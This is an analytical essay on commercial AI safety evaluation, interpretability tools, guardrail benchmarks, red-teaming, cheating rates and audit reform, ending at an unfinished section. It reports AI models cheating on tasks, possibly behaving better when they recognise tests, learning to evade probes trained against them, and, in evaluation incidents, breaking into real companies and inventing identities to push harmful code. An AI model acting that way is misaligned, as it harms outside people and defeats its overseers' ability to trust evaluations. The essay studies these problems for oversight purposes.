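Most of Goodfire's named partners came to it for science or reliability. OpenAI is the exception, and it came after its own models had caused a crisis. This is roughly what Shavell's model predicts, since Prima Mente gains directly from a better blood test and Rakuten from fewer leaks.

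Scientific work could still support safety work by paying researchers to improve the same methods. Arc needs to know what a DNA model has learned for much the same reason a safety researcher needs to know what a language model has learned. But Goodfire markets Silico partly on performance. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* says, "The same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable." A developer could buy the tools just to make its models more capable, and the purchase might then speed up AI development more than it improved safety.

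### The dispute over training on internal signals

Goodfire calls its larger plan "intentional design". In the company's view, developers today feed a model data, watch a few measures improve, and mostly don't know what the model has learned. With interpretability tools, they could find out during training and correct unwanted behavior before it became established. The hallucination experiment was the first demonstration of this plan. The plan is most attractive for qualities such as honesty about uncertainty, which developers want but can't easily check from a model's outputs alone.

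Critics worry that training a model against a detector teaches it to evade the detector. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe finds signs of deception, the model can reduce the penalty either by becoming honest or by representing its deception in a form that the probe doesn't recognise. The developer sees the same good score either way, but in the second case the model is still deceptive and the probe no longer detects it.

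Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and designed their experiment to avoid it. The model in training wrote the text, but the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed that text. The model in training therefore gained nothing by changing its own internal representation of a falsehood. After training, the probes identified good corrections just as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, so the trained model hadn't learned to evade them.

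This answers part of the objection, though Goodfire describes it as "only a first data point". The experiment trained a fairly small model for 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change the result. Even with a frozen copy, the model can cheat by learning to write text that misleads the copy. In the hallucination experiment, Gemini could check the claims by searching the web. No similar check exists for whether a model has hidden aims, so a developer might never notice that the model had learned to fool the frozen copy.

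*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of robots, describes an internal signal that failed as a reward. The study used SAE features from a robot's control model to score possible actions and choose among them. Actions that scored much higher than random ones were easy to find, but choosing them didn't make the robot succeed more often. This shows that a feature can look meaningful and still be a poor target. It doesn't show evasion, because the experiment involved no training or deception.

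Developers can weaken a detector even if they never use it as a reward. Suppose a training run produces 1,000 cases of cheating and a probe catches 900. If the developer discards those 900, the 100 that the probe missed still earn rewards. After many rounds, the model could learn to cheat mainly in ways the probe misses. Developers can more safely use the probe to find faulty tasks that reward cheating and then repair those tasks, as Goodfire also proposes. On ExploitGym, for instance, many of the agents had started to cheat because their task was impossible.

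A developer could also keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the finished model, as a teacher keeps some questions for the exam. McGrath has suggested a similar role for interpretability as a test set. Developers have less commercial reason to do this, because a detector used in training improves the product immediately, while one held in reserve mainly protects against a rare failure that may hurt other people. OpenAI's description of the agreement leaves open whether Goodfire's signals may be used as rewards. Knowing this would help outsiders judge how far to trust later clean results from the same probes.

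### Other sellers and free tools

Goodfire's history can't show whether interpretability has a market. The company has unusually experienced founders and enough money to survive years of losses. Startups that tried something similar and failed don't publish customer stories. Goodfire also chooses which projects to describe. Web Directions' *Don’t Fight Backprop*, a set of notes on an interview with Balsam and McGrath, lists selective publication of research as part of Goodfire's strategy for combining growth with its public mission.

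Goodfire's competitors include companies that solve the same problems without looking inside a model. Rakuten could have used a fine-tuned classifier, or a filter from one of the large security companies. Apollo's Watcher might compete more directly. Hobbhahn co-wrote a 2025 study on using probes to detect strategic deception, so Apollo has the expertise to add probes for customers who can give it access to activations.

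Much of the technology is free. Neuronpedia offers tools for steering models and tracing how their features interact, and the research group EleutherAI has published a type of probe that Goodfire tested for Rakuten. In January 2025 Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models. This is close to Ho's original idea of a free package with paid services, so customers are paying mostly for skilled staff and for software that can handle very large models.

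AI developers also employ their own interpretability researchers. Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, without a supplier. Some of Goodfire's work for OpenAI might therefore have happened anyway, though OpenAI's interest in buying the company suggests that its own staff couldn't do all of it quickly enough.

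## Tests of whether the products work

A vendor can sell a product that doesn't work, so tests are better evidence than sales. Guardrails are the easiest of the four products to test, because a message either contains an attack or doesn't. They also show that a product can score very well on a test and still be hard to use in practice.

### One million sessions a day

Suppose a company's chatbot handles one million sessions a day, of which 100 are attacks. The company buys a guardrail that detects 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions. Every day it catches 95 attacks and misses five. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.94 per cent, are real.

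The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of sessions that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When attacks are this rare, f matters much more than d. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alerts only to 0.99 per cent, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to 8.7 per cent.

If a person needs three minutes to check each alert, the company has to pay for about 500 hours of checking a day. If the guardrail blocks sessions automatically, it wrongly cuts off nearly 10,000 customers a day. The company will therefore look for a more lenient setting. Suppose it finds one that flags only 0.01 per cent of harmless sessions but detects 60 per cent of attacks. False alarms fall to 100 a day, and the guardrail misses 40 attacks instead of five. If a false alarm costs the company $2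 and a successful attack costs it $200, the change saves $19,800 a day in false alarms and costs $7,000 in extra attacks, so the lenient setting is better for the company.

This calculation uses the cost of a typical attack. An attack that happens once in three years and mostly harms people outside the company hardly affects the result, even if it is the kind that matters for catastrophic risk. The company can't learn from experience either, since three years of records might contain one such attack or none.

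### Independent comparisons of guardrails

Vendors and outsiders both publish comparisons of guardrails, and the outsiders' results are usually less flattering. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), a small comparison of three open tools, showed a trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. LLM Guard caught every attack in the test but raised the most false alarms. Vigil raised no false alarms but missed more attacks, and Rebuff came in between.

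*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, comparing specialised guardrails with general-purpose models simply told to judge each message. The three researchers worked with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a Paris research centre, on a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, and none of them works for a guardrail vendor. The best guardrail on ordinary harmful requests, Qwen3Guard, detected 94.9 per cent of them and flagged no harmless requests. Several general-purpose models were about as accurate but slower.

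A system that raises no false alarms in the test could still raise many in use. The test contained 300 harmless requests, and a system with a true false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them. In the example, a 1 per cent rate produced 9,999 false alarms a day. A buyer with a million sessions needs a test with many thousands of harmless messages, preferably its own.

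The results were worse for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Lakera Guard, the filter that Check Point bought, detected 95.3 per cent of them but also flagged 81.9 per cent of the harmless prompts. This figure isn't directly comparable to the rate below 0.5 per cent that Check Point advertised, because Waibl and colleagues had wrapped harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones, and real customers rarely write that way. On two collections of prompt injections, which used prompts from other researchers, Lakera Guard detected 95.6 per cent and flagged 14.4 per cent of harmless messages. PIGuard, an open detector, detected 92.1 per cent and flagged only 0.3 per cent.

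PIGuard did very badly in another test, although a buyer would choose it on those figures. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors that anyone can download, placing them where a company would install them, between an agent and its tools. Liu took two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (office work, banking and travel) and τ-bench (customer service), and replayed the correct steps without any AI model, so the tools' replies were certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks, replayed the same steps and marked every reply that had changed. He also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

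The table gives five of the results. The first two columns use each detector's normal setting. The other three show how many attacks each detector caught after Liu adjusted its setting to flag 1 per cent of harmless text.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo replies flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
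| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. One of the replies it blocked was a message confirming a password change. It did better on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside a tool's reply. PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of those attacks and 55.8 per cent of the others, so training on the wording didn't help. Liu found no overlap between the training data for Horizon-Labs' detector and any of the three tests, but the developers had trained the detector on text that looked like tools' replies.

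A company that picked a detector from a public ranking could easily pick the wrong one. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails on BIPIA's emails and tables in November 2025 and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect prompt injection. False alarms are easier to predict, because detectors that raised many on AgentDojo mostly did so on τ-bench too. A company can also measure them easily by running a week of its agent's ordinary traffic through a detector and counting the tasks it would have stopped.

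ProtectAI v2 is a free 2024 model from the startup that Palo Alto Networks later bought, so its results are weak evidence about the company's current product. Liu could not include detectors that vendors sell only as an online service, so his test leaves out much of what businesses pay for. His detection rates are also upper limits, because researchers have repeatedly shown that defences which stop a fixed list of attacks fail against attackers who adapt to them.

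Both comparisons have gaps on catastrophic risk. Waibl and colleagues included requests about biological and chemical weapons but left out loss of control because they considered it inapplicable to this kind of product. In Liu's tests, nearly every detector missed most of the injections meant to make an agent do an unrelated, harmless task. Such injections are a nuisance, but the failure to detect them shows that detectors depend heavily on attacks resembling known ones.

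### Probes and autoencoders against simpler methods

Interpretability tools can also be used as detectors. In Goodfire's work for Rakuten, probes built on a sparse autoencoder did better than probes on the raw activations, but in broader comparisons the simpler raw-activation probes have mostly done better.

In the 2025 study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder probes with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which an autoencoder should help, such as very few training examples, wrong labels, or differences between the training and test data. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but a researcher who could choose from both kinds did no better overall than one who had only the ordinary methods.

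*AxBench*, also from 2025, tested detection and steering on two of Google's Gemma models. Simple methods were best at detecting a concept, such as the difference in average activations that Goodfire used in its search for reward hacking. Telling the model in words what to do worked best for steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

These results don't contradict Goodfire's, since Rakuten's combination of synthetic training data and Japanese text was unusual. But they suggest that a customer who wants a detector should try an ordinary probe first. The case for an autoencoder is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, as when Prima Mente's researchers expected to find methylation and found fragment length instead. Benchmarks like these may undervalue autoencoders, because it is much harder to score a tool on finding things nobody had thought of.

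Ordinary probes, like guardrails, do worse on kinds of prompts they weren't trained on. Liu cites work by Fomin, who trained probes on 18 collections of malicious prompts. The probes scored lower on a collection left out of training than on new examples from the familiar ones. For a sabotage probe trained on invented examples, the difference between the training data and real cases would be larger.

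### What red-teamers found and what developers fixed

Red-teaming gives a more definite result than a detection rate. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on it. VentureBeat reports that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that before the launch engineers wrote fixes for what the testers found.

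The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same product and found the two vulnerabilities that OpenAI patched within one business day. Its demonstration attack succeeded about half the time, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). This is strong evidence that the test was useful, because the government's testers found and demonstrated flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed, and OpenAI fixed them.

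A list of repaired flaws is weak evidence that a product is now safe, because it doesn't show how many flaws remain. Two teams working separately could provide a rough estimate of that number. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. If the second team found the same share of all flaws, 40 per cent, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 14 between them, so they missed about six. This estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everybody to find, as the worst ones are likely to be. But developers who hire several red teams could publish the overlap with almost no extra work.

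In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan (2025) tested 22 models by inviting the public to attack them for a month. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded. The organisers awarded $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 for each success.

At a failure rate of 3.4 per cent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, since some models and requests are much harder than others, and a developer can ban an account that keeps trying. Still, a safeguard against weapons misuse has to stop the most patient attacker, and an average over all attempts can make it look stronger than it is. Gray Swan's later tests found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent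 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Models often have weaknesses that other developers already know how to fix. FAR.AI ran a common set of attacks against many models and found very large differences between them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it reports that every weakness belonged to a known class, and that other developers already had working defences against it. For models with these weaknesses, another red-teaming report would add little unless the developer was willing to act on it.

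### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often an agent cheats, for example by passing a check without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each did so 4.1 per cent of the time. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

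Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has full control over what it publishes (Gray Swan, 2026). It also sells private evaluations to developers, so it has a reason to keep them happy. But in at least one case it published a poor result for a partner. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks, and its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, at 94.3 per cent. The two least vulnerable models, both from Google, gave way 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attacks.

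Gray Swan argues that even low cheating rates add up, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent with 20 chances a day would cheat on about one day in seven if it took 0.8 per cent of them, and on more than half of all days if it took 4.1 per cent.

With only 25 scenarios, the average can also hide important differences between models, so a buyer needs the results for each scenario too. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 per cent, and so does a model that cheats 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. A company might be able to use the first model by keeping it away from one kind of task, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

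On CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October 2026, Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time, nearly three times its rate in the tracker. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 per cent of the time, while Grok and Gemini were at 78 and 75 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In both tests, Anthropic's model cheats much less than Grok or Gemini. The tests can therefore help a company choose a model, but they don't show how often that model would cheat in the company's own work. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so the rate depends partly on the prompt.

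Small differences between models' cheating rates may be due to chance. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. Chance alone can easily produce that gap of 2.7 percentage points. The rates also depend on how much cheating the evaluator detects. NIST warns that its own figures on cheating in agent benchmarks reflect what its detection tool found and are not an absolute measure of how models behave.

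A low rate of one kind of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee a low rate of a more dangerous kind. In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same family, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have improved the later model, or the two tests may measure different tendencies.

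Publishing test scenarios also lets developers train their models on them. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", but a developer can raise its scores either by making its models more honest or by training them on scenarios like Gray Swan's, as PIGuard's developers trained it on texts from BIPIA. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95 per cent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some scenarios private, but outsiders then have to trust results they can't reproduce.

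### Models that recognise tests

All these rates predict how models behave in actual use only if models behave the same way in tests. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, t its cheating rate when it recognises one, and c its cheating rate when it thinks the work is real. Then

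measured rate = r × t + (1 − r) × c

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats 8 per cent of the time when it thinks the work is real. Its measured rate is 0.8 per cent, a tenth of the rate its users would see. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves like this, but a score of 0.8 per cent can't rule it out. A high score is more informative, because a model that cheats in half of all tests does so even though it may know it is being tested.

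Evaluators can try to estimate r by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. They can also make tests more realistic, or look at records of real work. None of these methods gives them a sample of the situations that matter most, in which a model could do serious damage and believes it won't be caught.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to use a test to learn much about situations outside it. But he sees fairly strong evidence that today's models don't cheat to pursue long-term goals beyond their immediate task. That conclusion draws on many kinds of observation, which support it better than any single rate could. It applies only to current models, though, and a model with long-term goals would have more reason to hide them during a test.

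Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, which is partly why several of them attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Irregular, the commercial security tester, sets up fictional companies and asks a model to break in and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a set-up mistake that neither Irregular nor Anthropic had noticed. One of the fictional companies also shared its name with a real website.

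Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that four runs then broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. In a third incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility and noted that its plan would then be unacceptable, but persuaded itself that the scene was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic thinks newer models may be better at this, but three incidents are too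 few to show it.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests, and Meta reported a similar breach. The same post covered a separate incident at AISI, which had deliberately opened internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and services, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

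| | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | AI developers | British government |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by design |
| Known extent | Six of 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, plus cases at OpenAI and Meta | 10 of 122 runs |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, its customer | AISI's own security team |
| Time until someone noticed | About three months for the earliest cases | About three days |
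| Public account | No total number of incidents | Numbers, models, dates and causes |

The public tester, AISI, had an easier problem to notice than Irregular did, which makes its performance look better. One AISI run in 12 went wrong, and an agent's unusual network traffic set off an alarm. *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts Irregular's failure rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations, with failures usually coming after hundreds of steps. Irregular also points out that monitoring software flags nearly everything in a hacking test, because the model is supposed to attack things. As with guardrails, false alarms are a problem when real failures are rare. A monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have flagged about 1,400 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, in order to find six.

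That is a better excuse for slow detection than for the open connection. A tester can check whether a machine has internet access before the first run, without reading any logs. Irregular usually delivers its results in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for such checks, and its customers set or accept those deadlines. AISI had no customer to hurry it and still made a serious mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concedes that the institute had judged open access acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live, and some tasks contained errors that led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules.

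These mistakes also affect what the tests measured. If a model attacks a real company instead of working on the intended problem, the test doesn't show whether it could have solved that problem. A model given an impossible task may also behave worse than it would in ordinary work. The developers and AISI had switched off the filters that protect the public versions, so the incidents show what the models can do rather than what a paying user would normally see.

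The difference in disclosure probably has more to do with funding. AISI published a technical report within days of telling OpenAI what had happened. Irregular waited until its customers had made their own statements, then mainly discussed one incident that Anthropic had already described. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said of Irregular's post in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". A company with confidential contracts has less freedom to publish than a public body, and more to lose from a full account. But AISI also depends on developers, who give it access voluntarily, and it still named their models.

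Irregular's customers could have caught the problem earlier. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but it began to search them on 23 July only because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found all three incidents within two days. Expert buyers can verify an evaluator's work, as the theory of credence goods requires, but these buyers had not thought it worth the effort. The organisations that suffered the break-ins were not customers and had no say in how carefully anyone ran the tests.

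Irregular did not obviously lose much business over the exposure, either. Both OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they looked forward to working with it further. They may have expected it to be more careful now than an untested rival, or had few alternatives. If an evaluator can keep its largest clients after a failure this public, the threat of losing them won't do much to prevent another.

Irregular has promised more manual review of its tests and a guide to safer practice. AISI now requires a reason for every use of internet access and is adding live monitoring. Anthropic plans stricter checks on its vendors, which will make outside tests slower and more expensive. Anthropic and AISI both asked METR for an independent review of what went wrong, so donors may end up paying to check the work of both Irregular, a commercial evaluator, and AISI, a public one.

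## Experiments and records from other audit markets

AI developers have hired outside evaluators for only about four years, too short a time to show whether evaluators grow lenient or whether audit laws make people safer. Older audit markets have longer records, and in one of them researchers ran a randomised experiment on how auditors are chosen and paid.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors came for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

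The system had formal safeguards: an audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

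The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 by lot for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
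3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

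Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups.

### The effect on reports and on pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The re-checks found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. The auditors also put 73 per cent of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the re-checks found only 19 per cent. A made-up figure in that band makes the plant appear to comply without being suspiciously low.

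Across all pollutants, 55.7 per cent of the re-checks were within the limit, compared with about 84.5 per cent of the auditors' readings. The reform cut this 28.8-percentage-point gap by 23.4 points, or about 81 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed rules, so better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, since auditors of reformed plants still put 39 per cent of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

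The reform also reduced pollution, mostly water pollution. About six months after the last audits, emissions from plants under the reform were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from the comparison group. The size of this effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They consider the extreme readings genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

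The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants probably cut pollution because an honest report was most likely to bring them a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. For AI, this suggests that a more honest evaluation will change little unless a bad result has consequences for the developer.

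Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial can't isolate the effect of any one reform, because every reformed plant got the assigned auditor, the central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks together. The sample was too small to test them separately. The estimated 81 per cent cut in false reports comes from the last season of the second year, so it also includes the effect of the accuracy bonus.

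Auditors of reformed plants reported higher pollution from the first season, before the bonus existed, so the bonus can't account for the whole effect. Their readings then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar rise at the other plants. The re-checks probably mattered too, since auditors working under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had re-checked one of their clients. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonus or these re-checks, so something else may have caused the rise in readings and the improvement in accuracy.

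The parts also seem to depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, lenient auditors can win business even when someone re-checks their reports. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs has a reason to skip the measurements. The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for a scheme that copies only one part.

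| Feature | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Random assignment | Usually the developer's choice |
| Source of pay | Central fund, at a flat fee above cost | Developers, donors or governments |
| Re-checks | A random fifth of readings | Occasional reviews, but no routine repeats |
| Measurable standard | A legal limit for each pollutant | Mostly limits that developers set for themselves |
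| Penalties | Closure, or loss of water and power | Possible restrictions in the EU; none under the White House Accord |

Re-checking a fifth of the work may not be enough for AI, because there are few frontier models. If each report has a one-in-five chance of a re-check, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked, but an evaluator who files two has a 36 per cent chance. To deter dishonesty as strongly in AI, a regulator would have to repeat most evaluations of frontier models.

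Evaluation results are also harder to reproduce than pollution readings. Two honest chemists who sample the same pipe should get similar results. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating, so two honest evaluators could report very different results. An accuracy bonus would need rules for such choices, set before the test.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

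The Gujarat reform made auditors more honest but didn't lead more plants to submit audits. In the first year, 30 per cent of plants under the reform and 26 per cent of the others submitted no audit, although some of these may have been exempt. Missing audits were a much bigger problem in New York City.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post it publicly, and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to applicants.

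The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, for example because a person made the final decision. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, because in every case the website has no audit on it. The law was also meant to help applicants protect themselves, but *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

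A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller covered the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance website. Some of the 17 may not be actual violations, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the city's reviews were superficial.

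The comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that officials had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Those are the employers a regulator most needs to find. The fines are fairly large, at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day according to RiskTemplate. If the city detected the violation, an employer that went a full year without a required audit could owe more than $500,000.

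New York lacked reliable re-checks, and it left employers to judge whether the law applied to them. Identifying who is covered is easier in frontier AI, because a regulator can easily list the few companies that train the most capable models, but listing the models inside each company is harder. A rule that covered only released models would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If developers can decide which models a rule covers, they have much the same discretion as New York's employers.

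### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which fits the theory that the prospect of future fees makes a rater lenient.

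Another 2011 study that they cite, by Griffin and Tang, examined a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by a pool of loans or bonds). One team produced the ratings and another monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate than those of the more business-minded ratings team, and the gap predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than its ratings reflected. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if its technical staff reached harsher conclusions than those in the report its managers agreed with the client. Keeping the staff's original conclusions for a regulator to inspect would help expose this.

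Both studies are observational, and an agency's largest clients may differ from its other clients in ways that affect their ratings. The studies are still more informative than the theory alone, because they compare judgements of the same companies or securities.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront, one of the remedies that Bolton and colleagues recommend. Issuers could still choose their agency, as OpenAI still chooses its assessors.

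The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

Andersen had far more to lose than any AI evaluator does today, so under the leniency condition it should have audited Enron honestly. One explanation is that losing Enron would have immediately hurt the people who handled the account, while the firm as a whole would bear most of the damage from a scandal. A large consulting firm that evaluates AI could have the same problem even if no single developer matters much to its total revenue. But one notorious case can't show how often consulting fees corrupt audits, because auditors who resist the pressure get little attention.

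The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It put auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates failures and sets fines. It also restricted the other services auditors could sell to clients. Three former heads of the securities regulator argued for making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt this. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their trial in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of.

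Frontier AI has no industry-wide equivalent of that oversight body, although California's licensing law is a step towards one. Koivula and Tlaie point to other ties that such a body would have to regulate. An evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer that used to employ them, or hope to work for one later.

### The allegations against Delve

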